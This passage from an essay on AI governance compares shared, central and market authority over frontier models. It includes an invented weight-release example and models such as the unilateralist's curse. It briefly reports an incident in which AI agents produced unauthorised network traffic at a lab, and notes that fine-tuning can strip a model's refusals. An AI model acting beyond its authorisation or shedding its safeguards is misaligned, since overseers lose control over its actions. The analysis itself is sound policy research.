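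Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also want some authority to move temporarily to the centre if capabilities advance quickly and create risks for the whole system, and to move back if the rules become too rigid. They suggest agreeing on triggers for these moves, such as a threshold for market concentration, but set no values for them. It also matters who decides that a trigger has been met, since a central body has an interest in keeping its temporary powers.

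They warn that a federated design can turn into "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. To prevent this, they would keep the central bodies small but powerful and let the dispersed ones act fast. They would limit international coordination to existential risks, basic rights and the compatibility of systems, and let countries differ on the rest. The analysis assumes liberal democracies with market economies, so it does not cover every country that produces frontier models.

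### Rules that link the levels

Any structure with several levels needs rules for passing decisions between them, and the most basic of these set out who has the right to decide what. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask every AI laboratory to publish a "governance map" of who can stop a training run or a release, who can override that person, and where an override must be reported. They also want a named individual, not just a committee, to be responsible for each important decision. Boundaries between institutions have to be explicit enough for a court to enforce, as Rost notes of task-specific bodies. For example, a court could enforce a rule that nobody may publish the weights of a model above a stated size without the regulator's permission, but "the regulator deals with serious risks" is too vague.

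Minimum standards are rules that lower levels may exceed but not undercut. There is some disagreement about where they should come from. In interviews for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), people from developing countries tended to prefer strong top-down guidance that they could adapt, because writing their own rules is expensive. Those from developed countries preferred subsidiarity, with local experiments that later inform international standards.

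Escalation rules determine how a dispute moves to a higher level. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' scheme, an outside supervisor takes a concern to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Without time limits, the laboratory could win a dispute by delaying. The supervisor also needs the power to stop certain actions, because a warning has little effect if everyone knows that no order will follow.

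A veto lets one body block a decision, while an appeal lets another body reverse it. Each additional veto raises the chance of blocking both bad decisions and good ones. If five bodies hold vetoes and each wrongly refuses one sound proposal in ten, independently of the others, about 41% of sound proposals will fail. Appeals can correct some of these errors, but they take time.

Under mutual recognition, bodies accept each other's tests so that a developer need not repeat them in every country. They may accept only the test results, or also each other's verdict on whether the model is safe enough. Two regulators can agree that a model completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks but disagree about whether that is acceptable. If each had to accept the other's verdict, the more lenient regulator would in effect decide for both. Companies' own standards are also hard to compare, and *Open Problems in Frontier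 AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the consistent use of criteria for acceptable risk as an unsolved problem.

Emergency powers allow a body to act first and face review later. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how fast a national government can move. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Rost, citing the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, warns that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand. An expiry date helps limit this, especially if a different body has to approve any renewal.

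Finally, the design needs a rule for changing its rules. If the top level can rewrite all of them alone, it has only delegated its authority, and the system is not polycentric. Requiring unanimity for every change would let one member preserve rules written for models that nobody uses any more. A possible compromise is to let each level change its own procedures but require the consent of the affected levels before any power moves between them.

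### A worked example: publishing a model's weights

The following example is invented, including its institutions, deadlines and test scores. It begins inside a company because, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes, private firms now make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including when to release it.

A developer wants to publish the weights of a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The developer's home country belongs to an international council of AI regulators, whose 30 members accept each other's test results but not each other's verdicts.

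| Who decides | What they decide | On what evidence | If there is disagreement | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's release officer, a named person | Whether to apply for publication, sell access only, or withhold the model | The developer's own tests, including attempts to remove the safeguards | The head of safety can appeal to the board, which must reply in writing | 2 weeks |
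| An outside evaluator, paid from a fund shared by all developers | Whether the evidence is sound, and how serious the risk is | Its own tests, with full access to the weights | The developer can request a second evaluator, and the regulator receives both reports | 6 weeks |
| The national regulator | Whether to permit publication, set conditions or refuse | The evaluators' reports, and advice on how fast users can repair their software | The developer can appeal to a court, but may not publish in the meantime | 30 days |
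| The international council | Whether to suspend a national permit | The same file, and evidence of harm in other countries | Five members can demand a review, and suspension needs a two-thirds vote | 2 weeks to demand a review, then up to 90 days' suspension |

The developer prepares a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Published weights can be used in any setting, so the case must cover anything a skilled stranger might do with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore recommends that developers attack their own models before release. It recommends training the model further on harmful tasks, editing its weights and testing what it can then do, because a few steps of further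 training can often remove its refusals.

The model in the example refuses nearly every harmful request when its safeguards are intact. After the developer's staff remove them, it breaks into 60 of 100 test systems. The head of safety objects to publication, but the board sides with the release officer. The objection and the board's reply go into the file.

The evaluator repeats the attack and gets a similar score. It then must judge the marginal risk, which is how much the model would add to what attackers already have. The best model that anyone can download breaks into 35 of the systems, and the best closed model, available only as a paid service, breaks into 65. The developer argues that its model adds nothing new. The evaluator replies that the provider of a paid service can watch for abuse and close accounts, so the relevant comparison is with the downloadable model. The two sides agree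 on every score, so further testing cannot settle the dispute.

Open models can perform almost as well as closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model.

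The framework by Tse and colleagues sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model with ordinary precautions, and a yellow-zone model only in stages or with restricted access. They cannot publish a red-zone model while the risk remains. The evaluator puts the model in the yellow zone.

The regulator must now judge how much risk the country can absorb. Its advisers estimate that hospitals and power companies need three months to repair the flaws the model can find, so the regulator permits a staged release. Approved security firms use the model first, then the public gets a monitored paid service, and the weights are released last. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in a similar order, with selected security partners testing it in controlled settings before wider access and, eventually, the release of the full weights.

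Five other members of the council demand a review because their hospitals run older software and would need a year to prepare. They do not dispute the test results. Tse and colleagues treat a society's resilience as part of the threshold, so the same model can be acceptable in one country and too dangerous in another. The council votes to suspend publication of the weights for 90 days, while the security firms continue to use the model.

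During those 90 days, a developer in a country outside the council publishes a model that breaks into 55 of the systems. Withholding the first model now prevents much less harm. When the suspension ends, the five countries lack the two-thirds majority needed to renew it, so the national permit takes effect and the first model's developer publishes its weights.

### Where the example strains

The regulator can reverse a mistaken refusal a month later, but it can never undo a mistaken permit once the weights are released. The rules therefore bar the developer from publishing while an appeal is pending, and silence from any body has to count as a refusal. But this gives anyone who can cause a delay something close to a veto, including an evaluator with no formal power to block a release.

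Emergency powers work only until the last stage, when the model's weights are published. While the model is a paid service, a government can have it switched off within days, as in June 2026. After publication, the government can ask websites to take down their copies and urge users to repair their software, but it cannot switch off copies on private machines. Publication also makes outside supervision harder because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, there is no longer a company for a supervisor to work inside.

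A test of marginal risk can also miss a gradual increase. Suppose successive open models break into 35, 42, 49 and 56 of the systems. Each adds only seven to what attackers could already do, so a regulator using only this test might approve them all. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up and recommend periodic reviews of the total. A fixed upper limit would be stricter, but it would lose much of its purpose once someone outside the council exceeded it.

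One permissive jurisdiction is enough to undo the council's work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (*Beyond the Binary*, 2025) note that a company can freely publish a model that another company considers too dangerous to release, and the chance that somebody will do so grows with the number of capable developers. No single government has authority over all of them. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to Hedlin (*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026). The United States reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies from its voluntary review of frontier models (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026).

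Wider membership would help, but a country with a strong open-weight industry may see little reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would combine national regulation and an international AI agency with an agreement on chips. Control over chips could give outsiders a reason to join if they could not otherwise buy enough chips, but it would do nothing about models that already exist.

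The levels also work at different speeds. If every body in the example uses all its allotted time, the process takes 190 days, or a little over six months, even without a court case. Hedlin reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. While the council and the other bodies review one model, developers elsewhere could plausibly publish an equally capable one.

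Shorter deadlines would also be risky. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. They propose that laboratories publish how long each generation of models takes to build and how long it takes to check, and commit in advance to the checks they must complete before the next step. A growing gap between the two times would be a warning, although neither would show that a model is safe.

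The council could receive the evaluator's report at the same time as the regulator, which would save a few weeks, but it would then have to start its review before the decision was made. The six weeks of outside evaluation could also be shortened if evaluators already worked inside the company, as some developers now allow, and began their tests before training ended.

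## The arguments for shared authority, central authority and the market

In the worked example, one developer outside the council undid much of what 30 regulators had achieved. Advocates of central authority expect this to happen whenever several developers can each decide for themselves. Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous model is released is 40%, compared with 5% for a single developer.

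Advocates of markets and of shared authority worry more about a single developer whose mistakes and ambitions might go unchecked. Each camp tends to stress what its own arrangement does best, so it helps to judge all three by the same criteria. Six matter most for AI: use of local knowledge, speed, treatment of spillovers, legitimacy, control of catastrophic risk, and resistance to capture. Capture occurs when an organised minority, or an interest that a governing body is supposed to govern, controls that body.

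### A single project or agency

Another argument for central authority is that competition discourages caution. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, explains it without taking a side. A leading developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may need to pause so that its staff can build and test safeguards. If rivals are close behind, it could lose to someone less careful during the pause, whereas a developer with no close rivals would have time to finish the work.

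Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes how to create such a developer. By AGI, Forethought means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A coalition of democracies would develop it jointly, and members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for the ability to stop and start development. It thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. A monopoly could also rule out the most dangerous uses, and its model weights would be easier to protect from theft.

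The project is modelled on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive information, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing a model's fundamental aims would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders, and those eight could pass nothing without its support. Each founder would also have access to a kill switch for the data centres.

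The project would be a central authority for the rest of the world, but power inside it would be divided. Forethought thinks most of the benefit comes from combining a monopoly with limits on the leading country, which might otherwise become a dictatorship.

The monopoly is hard to secure. Bostrom notes that an international project would not by itself remove competing companies or stop powerful countries from starting their own projects. Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and other socialist countries from building a rival system, Intersputnik. Forethought would offer countries that give up frontier training cheap access to the project's models and a share of its equity, and would exclude countries that don't from AI-related trade. China could join later. If it stayed out, the result might be the race the project was meant to prevent.

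Forethought only tentatively prefers such a project. It sees a greater risk of abuse of power, bureaucratic decisions and less innovation there than with well-regulated private companies.

A central authority could also license models instead of building them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. An agency like this could slow a race between American companies but not one between countries. None of the bills overrides stronger state laws, so even these proposals leave some authority with the states.

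### Private ownership under public rules

The main market proposals assume that governments set rules. Without those rules, a developer would answer only to its investors and customers. If someone used its model to attack a hospital, no price or contract would account for the hospital's losses, and the hospital could not sue, because lawsuits also depend on public law. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, think markets have an important role because the people who understand AI best are mostly those who build and sell it. They also argue that there are still some tasks only government can do.

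Bostrom's proposal, open global investment, leaves AGI development to private companies and lets investors in any country buy shares in them. He describes it as an ideal that the status quo partly approximates, and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments could all invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Shares would carry votes as well as a claim on profits. A company's board would meet more often than most boards do and have more resources for internal oversight.

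A shareholder's voting power could differ from their share of profits. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, while the other classes might go to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If founders held 1% of the shares, all in Class C, and everyone else held Class A, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Wide ownership therefore does not guarantee that control is widely spread, which Bostrom would also like.

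The host government, probably the US government, would keep the power to block products, halt development until a model meets safety standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. It would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Investors might doubt these promises, so the company could place data centres in several countries. A group of countries could also hold keys that let them jointly disable the hardware. Forethought wants such kill switches mainly to prevent one country from taking control of AGI, whereas Bostrom suggests them to protect investors from expropriation.

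Bostrom's case rests mostly on feasibility. Property and corporate law are old and well tested, whereas governments would have to invent a new international body under great pressure. Wealthy and powerful people in many countries would own shares and so have a reason to defend the arrangement. Rival governments that owned part of the leading company might feel somewhat less need to race against it, though Bostrom doubts this would currently make any of them stop.

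He does not say whether there should be one AGI company or many. With many, his proposal is close to present conditions. With one, the government might waive antitrust law, help the company buy its competitors and restrict rivals' access to chips. The company would be privately owned but would otherwise resemble Forethought's monopoly. Whether AGI should be privately owned is therefore a separate question from how many developers there should be.

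*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* collects the main objections to the model. China limits foreign investment, and even the United States may be unable to credibly promise never to seize an AGI company. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely the model is, not how desirable. Wei Dai objects that the model rewards company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom answers that it might be bad to punish people retroactively for following existing incentives, though the model would allow higher taxes on them. That reply addresses past actions, but the same incentives would still apply to future investors.

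### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose applying market competition to oversight. They argue that legislatures struggle to translate goals into technical requirements quickly, and that industry standards bodies have more of the expertise but no mandate from voters to settle questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate.

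In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every car company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which one and can switch later. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence, which is meant to stop regulators from competing by accepting more accidents.

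For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark use the example of biological weapons. The government would require high confidence that determined attackers could not get a model to help them make certain toxins. A group of experts would decide which testing firms met that standard and would make the standard more specific as methods improved. By a fixed date, every frontier developer would need a contract with a licensed firm, even if it planned to publish its model's weights.

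Private regulators could also work across borders. For example, a facial recognition company could gain access to Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates by hiring one regulator that all three have licensed. The countries could still set different targets for how accurately the system must identify different groups. The United States and China could each license only the regulators they trusted, without first agreeing on technical standards.

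The most direct objection is that developers would choose and pay the firms that judge them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this rewards leniency, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. But insurers may not be able to judge the risk. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they cannot see which models their clients use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still can't verify enough about their clients to discipline them instead of just charging them for the risk.

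The idea appears in both state and federal legislation. LawAI reports that Connecticut is setting up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers. Certification would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability. The FRONTIER Act, one of the three federal bills, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors.

### Professional bodies, insurers and buyers

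In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers defends shared authority but rejects the form that many activists favour. His examples include the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which want to move authority to the communities that AI affects. These groups favour federations of community-owned infrastructure for small, specialised models, and would ban some systems, such as facial recognition. Chalmers traces their ideas to nineteenth-century anarchism.

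Chalmers first asks who would belong to the community. An AI system may affect people who live far apart and have conflicting interests. The people who attend consultations are usually activists, academics and participation professionals, so an organised minority could easily take over. A federation of communities would also need someone to pay for compute, set technical standards and settle disputes over data. Chalmers thinks communities lack the money, skills and legal authority to do this by voluntary agreement. He adds that small models would sacrifice what larger ones can achieve, but his example, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, is an odd one because it is itself a specialised model.

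These objections are weaker against institutions with defined members, such as a data cooperative or a computing cluster shared by five universities, because it is clear who may vote. The lack of money and authority is still a problem for them.

Chalmers would rely on institutions that mostly exist already, and no legislature would have to act first. Oncologists learn where an AI tool fails by using it on patients, and a central regulator cannot have that knowledge in advance. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members consider unsafe. An insurer could charge doctors more for ignoring professional standards, and a hospital's purchasing officer could reject products that did not meet them. Each body would have limited authority, and a developer would need to satisfy all of them instead of capturing one regulator.

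Large customers may have particular influence. Miles Brundage makes a similar argument in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). He expects that businesses buying AI models may demand independent audits before trusting the models, and that insurers and investors could demand them too.

But Chalmers admits that nested institutions cannot undo the concentration of frontier AI in a few companies. His checks mainly govern how people use models. He leaves it to states, acting alone or together, to secure frontier weights and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A hospital can refuse to buy a model, but that won't stop the developer from training a more dangerous one unless many other customers leave too.

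A reader's comment on the essay raises another difficulty. The fishers and farmers whom Elinor Ostrom studied wanted to preserve the resource they used, but taxi drivers might call self-driving cars unsafe because they want to keep their jobs. A medical association might reject a tool that does its members' work for the same reason. Overlapping authority offers some protection, since an insurer that could save money if the tool reduced errors would have a reason to challenge the association. But the challenge would have no effect if the association could veto the tool on its own.

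### Wide power without fragmented government

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives a more abstract reason to share power. Moral public goods are things many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries, but each person would rather others paid for them.

Suppose a million people each have one unit of resources. A unit spent on a private project is worth 1,000 points to its owner and nothing to anyone else. A unit spent on a shared good is worth one point to everyone. If everyone chooses private projects, each person gets 1,000 points. If everyone contributes to the shared good, each gets a million. But a person who chooses a private project while all the others contribute gets 1,000,999, so everyone is tempted not to contribute.

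A dictator who owned all million units would spend them on private projects, because each unit is worth 1,000 times more to the dictator that way. The shared good therefore gets funded only if power is spread over many people and there is a way to make them contribute. In a version with ten billion people and $100 trillion, Forethought finds that people spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they coordinate and nothing if they do not.

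Forethought concludes that power should be widely distributed but that governance should not be highly fragmented. It opposes a world of millions of independent polities with no way to compel contributions, and favours governments that can tax people for goods they vote for. It was at first optimistic about voluntary contracts, which are also central to Krier's proposal for bargaining between AI agents, but found the free-rider problem hard to avoid even if superintelligent AI made negotiation easy. For instance, people might change their own values so that they no longer wanted the shared good and had no reason to pay for it.

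The result depends on what people want. In the example, every extra unit is worth as much as the last. If people spent a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods, as some behaviour today suggests, coordination would not make them spend more. Under some other assumptions, spreading resources more widely would reduce spending on shared goods. The argument is about dividing wealth after an enormous technological change, not about licensing models. It supports layered authority in general, provided that some level can compel people to contribute, but it does not show which level should approve a release.

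### The six criteria applied

Local knowledge is an argument for shared authority over how AI is used, because doctors, teachers and engineers see different failures. Regulatory markets could also use this knowledge if engineers left AI companies to start firms that regulate those companies. Local knowledge matters less for decisions about dangerous capabilities, because a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen doesn't depend on where that person lives. Elinor Ostrom's police studies found a similar split between neighbourhood policing and crime laboratories.

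Speed includes how long an arrangement takes to set up and how fast it acts afterwards. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* estimates that Bostrom's model would take months to establish and that projects modelled on CERN or Intelsat would take years, though some of its ratings are its compilers' judgement. International agreement can be slow. Hadfield and Clark recall an attempt to harmonise medical device rules that began in 1992 and had failed after twenty years. Once a central authority exists, it can act fast, as the US government did when it restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

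Bostrom expects AGI development to become too fast for ordinary rule-making, and compares it to a military campaign, in which commanders must use their own judgement. He suggests putting government representatives inside the company developing AGI or creating an oversight board that monitors it continuously. Shared authority can begin with whichever bodies are ready, but decisions that need several approvals take longer.

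Spillovers are the clearest weakness of markets. Bostrom notes that AGI could affect shareholders in ways beyond profit, so they might press a company to avoid harm. That helps people who own shares, but others would depend on governments and charities for protection. A central project can take account of effects on its members but may neglect everyone else. Shared authority handles spillovers well when a larger body includes everyone affected, as in Ostrom's irrigation systems. For the release of a frontier model, that body would have to cover most of the world.

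Each arrangement is vulnerable to capture in a different way. A single authority gives lobbyists one target, and whoever captures it controls the whole system. Private regulators need clients and may cheat to win them. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as cases in which governments relied on intermediaries and supervised them badly. In their scheme, a government might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and the regulators would have a reason to expose each other's cheating. But they concede that an industry of two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators, and frontier AI is close to that. Shared authority makes the whole system harder to capture, though individual bodies may serve their own members.

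Bostrom argues that his model is fairer than a project belonging to one country, since a US government project would exclude 95.8% of humanity. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. World stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while the US project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal influence over it. Both figures are extremely high, and shares with extra votes would make control less equal than ownership. Forethought calls its own list of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible option. Regulatory markets have a better claim to legitimacy where elected governments set the outcomes. Professional bodies answer to their members, who are rarely the people most affected.

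Catastrophic risk is the best argument for a central authority, provided that the authority really has a monopoly. Shared authority can be safer or more dangerous than a single decision-maker, depending on how it divides the decision rights. If ten bodies can each release a model, one mistake is enough to release a dangerous one, as in the example of the ten developers. If three bodies must all approve a release and each wrongly approves 5% of dangerous models, all three will approve about one dangerous model in 8,000. That assumes their mistakes are independent, which is optimistic if they rely on the same tests. Their vetoes also do not bind developers elsewhere. Market proposals rely on a government being willing to stop a profitable company. Bostrom accepts that a pause in AI development would fit a different proposal better.

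In the table, a dagger (†) marks entries that are supported only by argument. The others have at least some support from data or past cases, mostly from outside AI.

| Criterion | Shared authority | Central authority | Market with public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Strong for decisions about use | Weak for use, adequate for specialised testing | Good if engineers move into regulation † |
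| Speed | Quick to begin, slow when many must approve † | Slow to set up internationally, then fast | Quick to set up, but oversight may lag † |
| Spillovers | Good if a larger body covers everyone affected | Good for members, uncertain for outsiders † | Poor unless government requires more † |
| Resistance to capture | Hard to capture as a whole, but bodies may favour their members † | One target, with everything at stake † | Weak if regulators depend on clients and government supervises them badly |
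| Legitimacy | Members have a say, the wider public often does not † | Depends on which countries belong † | Shareholder votes follow wealth, though elected governments can set outcomes |
| Catastrophic risk | Strong with joint vetoes, weak with separate rights to release † | Strong if rivals stop, but one mistake affects everyone † | Depends on government's willingness to halt development † |

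## What mathematical models predict

Arguments about who should govern AI often depend on quantities, such as how much harm crosses a border or how often a regulator makes mistakes. Mathematical models make these quantities explicit, so researchers can find the point where one arrangement becomes better than another. Economists, philosophers and game theorists have built several models that bear on the choice between central and shared authority. Some describe AI developers, and others describe public services or climate agreements. The players in these models are invented, so the percentages they produce are not forecasts.

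### Local rules and spillovers

The classic result in favour of local decisions is the economist Wallace Oates's 1972 decentralisation theorem. It applies to a public service or rule that affects only the community that adopts it and costs the same whether a local or a central government provides it. Under these conditions, giving each community the level that suits it best is at least as good as imposing any single level on everyone.

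Suppose two communities choose how strict their AI rules should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. One wants 2 and the other wants 8. Each community's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it wants and the rule it gets, so large mismatches count for much more than small ones. Under a uniform rule of 5, each community loses 9, and the total of 18 is the lowest possible under any uniform rule. If each community sets its own rule, neither loses anything.

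The result can change if the lenient community's rule lets harm cross the border and a uniform rule would prevent it. Local rules are still better if that harm is 10, which is less than the uniform rule's loss of 18, but the uniform rule is better if the harm is 20. The threshold depends on how much the communities disagree. If they wanted 4 and 6, a uniform rule of 5 would create a loss of only 2, so a cross-border harm of 3 would be enough to justify it.

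The economists Besley and Coate studied a fuller model of two communities in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*. As Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) summarise it in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, decentralised provision is better when spillovers between the communities are weak, because the gain from suiting local preferences outweighs the loss from neglecting the neighbours, but central provision is better when spillovers are strong.

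The theorem compares local rules with a central government that imposes the same rule everywhere. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives two reasons to expect such uniformity. A central agency seldom knows what people in each place want, and it faces political pressure to treat every area equally. Besley and Coate point out that the usual disadvantages of centralisation would disappear if a benevolent central government could vary its provision from place to place. Such a government could set 2 and 8 itself and adjust them for any harm across the border. A national AI regulator could likewise write different rules for hospitals and video games if it knew enough about both.

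A layered arrangement can do better than either a uniform rule or purely local rules. Suppose the spillover harm comes entirely from rules laxer than 5, and a central body sets 5 as a minimum standard. The lenient community would lose 9, the strict one would lose nothing because it could keep its 8, and no harm would cross the border. The total loss of 9 is half that of the uniform rule, and purely local rules would do better only if the spillover were below 9.

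Central governments can also leave decisions to communities and pay them to take account of their neighbours. In 1972, Oates proposed matching grants, which cover a larger share of local spending the larger the spillover. For example, a government might pay 40% of the cost of securing a data centre if 40% of the benefit went to people elsewhere. In a few models, communities make such payments to each other without a central body, though Agrawal and colleagues regard these models as exceptions.

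Larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for central control. According to *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007), if communities spend more on a public good when they decide separately, a larger spillover lets everyone benefit more from the extra spending. Safety research might work this way if countries competing for prestige spent more on it than a joint body would, because the findings are useful everywhere.

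Governments may also weaken their rules to attract companies. Oates finds that competition between governments leads to efficient decisions in simple models but can lead to lax standards in more realistic ones. He knows of only one study that estimates the damage, a set of simulations by Ian Parry. In most of them the loss was modest, at around 3 cents per dollar of revenue. But Parry modelled regional taxes on capital, so his estimate may not apply to AI rules. There are only a few frontier developers, and each may have much more bargaining power over governments than an ordinary investor.

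### The unilateralist's curse and the cost of vetoes

In Oates's model, each community's rules mainly affect that community, but a developer's decision to publish a model's weights takes effect everywhere. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations of this kind, in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. In its model, all the members want what is best for everybody and none is biased, but each one's estimate of the action's value contains a random error. If the action is harmful, each member has some probability *p* of judging it beneficial, and the probability that at least one of *N* members goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

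For the ten developers in the earlier example, who each had a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the formula gives a 40% chance that at least one releases it. For five such developers, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The risk is this high even though the average developer judges the danger correctly, because the most optimistic developer can release the model alone. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

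Bostrom and colleagues use the introduction of rabbits to Australia as one of their historical examples. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had hardly any wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If the five developers decide jointly instead, the result depends on the voting rule. The table assumes that each developer approves a dangerous release with probability 0.05 and a good one with probability 0.8.

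| Who can release a model | Chance that a dangerous model gets out | Chance that a good model gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 22.6% | 99.97% |
| One developer who decides for all | 5% | 80% |
| A majority of the five | 0.12% | 94% |
| All five together | 0.00003% | 33% |

Majority voting releases fewer dangerous models than a single decision-maker and blocks fewer good ones. Unanimity gives every developer a veto, which almost eliminates dangerous releases but also blocks two-thirds of good models. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic member determines the outcome. They cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

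Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous release would do. Suppose 90 of every 100 models are good. Compared with majority voting, requiring unanimity would block about 55 more good models and prevent about 0.012 dangerous releases. Unanimity is therefore worthwhile only if one dangerous release does more harm than about 4,800 good releases do good. That seems unlikely for a hiring tool but possible for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

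These figures hold only if the developers' mistakes are independent. If the five developers share a safety test that leads all of them to the wrong decision in 2% of cases, the chance that a majority approves a dangerous model rises from 0.12% to just over 2%, even if each developer's overall error rate stays at 5%. If all their mistakes were shared, voting would be no safer than letting one developer decide. Adding voters therefore helps less than giving them different tests and sources of information.

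The vote also has to bind everyone who has such a model, which the council's vote in the earlier worked example did not. If a sixth developer ignores the vote and has the same 5% error rate, the chance of a dangerous release rises back to about 5.1%.

It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act can be skewed, because others may have decided long ago that the action was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability. A laboratory that refused to build a dangerous model would have no vote on releasing it, and neither would the people the release might harm.

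Groups can reduce the unilateralist's curse without voting if each member requires a higher estimated value before acting. In one of the paper's examples, the value of an action and the errors in judging it both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each member of a group of two should then act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and in a group of four the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the curse does not apply to every kind of decision-maker. But a developer can choose the right threshold only if it knows roughly how many others could release a similar model, and rivals may want to hide that they can.

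Independent action has also done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past other pressures discouraged people from acting alone. The case for acting alone seems strongest when the damage is limited or reversible, which is not true of publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

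### A race between developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who profit from acting first, unlike the actors in the unilateralist's curse. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread in a population when players tend to copy those who earn more. The population is 100 virtual developers who race against each other in pairs.

Each race takes a number of rounds, and in every round a developer either follows safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost 1 unit per round and slow the developer down. In the main example, a developer who skips them works 1.5 times as fast. Both kinds of developer earn a little from selling products during the race, but an unsafe developer earns nothing in any round when others discover its conduct. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, and two developers who finish together share it.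 An unsafe developer also risks a disaster that would wipe out everything it has gained.

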